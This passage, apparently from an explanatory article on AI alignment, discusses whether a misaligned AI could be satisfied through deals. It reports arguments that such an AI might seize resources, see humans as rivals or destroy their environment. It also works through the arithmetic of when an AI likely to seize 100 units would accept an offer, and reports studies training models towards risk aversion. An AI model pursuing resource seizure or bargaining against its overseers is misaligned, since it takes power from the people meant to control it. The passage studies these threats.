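Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that satisfying an AI would not make people safe. It might see people as a threat because they could build a rival, or it might destroy their environment while collecting the little it needed.

Others reply that training can shape these preferences. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model towards chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the targets. Pihlakas argues in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* for goals that, like body temperature, have a right level, so that too much is as bad as too little.

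Moderate caution would not be enough to make an AI accept a small offer. An AI whose value grows with the square root of its resources, and which has a 90 per cent chance of seizing 100 units, would refuse any offer below 81, compared with 90 for a linear one. Developers would need something much closer to a ceiling, which has drawbacks for them too. Smith and colleagues chose a logarithm over a bounded curve for their agents' gains because the bounded curve gave very little weight to further improvement once a score passed 1. A system that is easily satisfied may also stop working early.

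Training a model to be risk-averse can also change its other preferences. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes training models on twelve versions of a risk-averse "constitution", a written account of the character that developers want a model to have, to make deals with a misaligned AI feasible. The training also strengthened the models' preference for immediate rewards. The researchers advise against relying on it as a safety measure until they understand why risk aversion and this preference go together.
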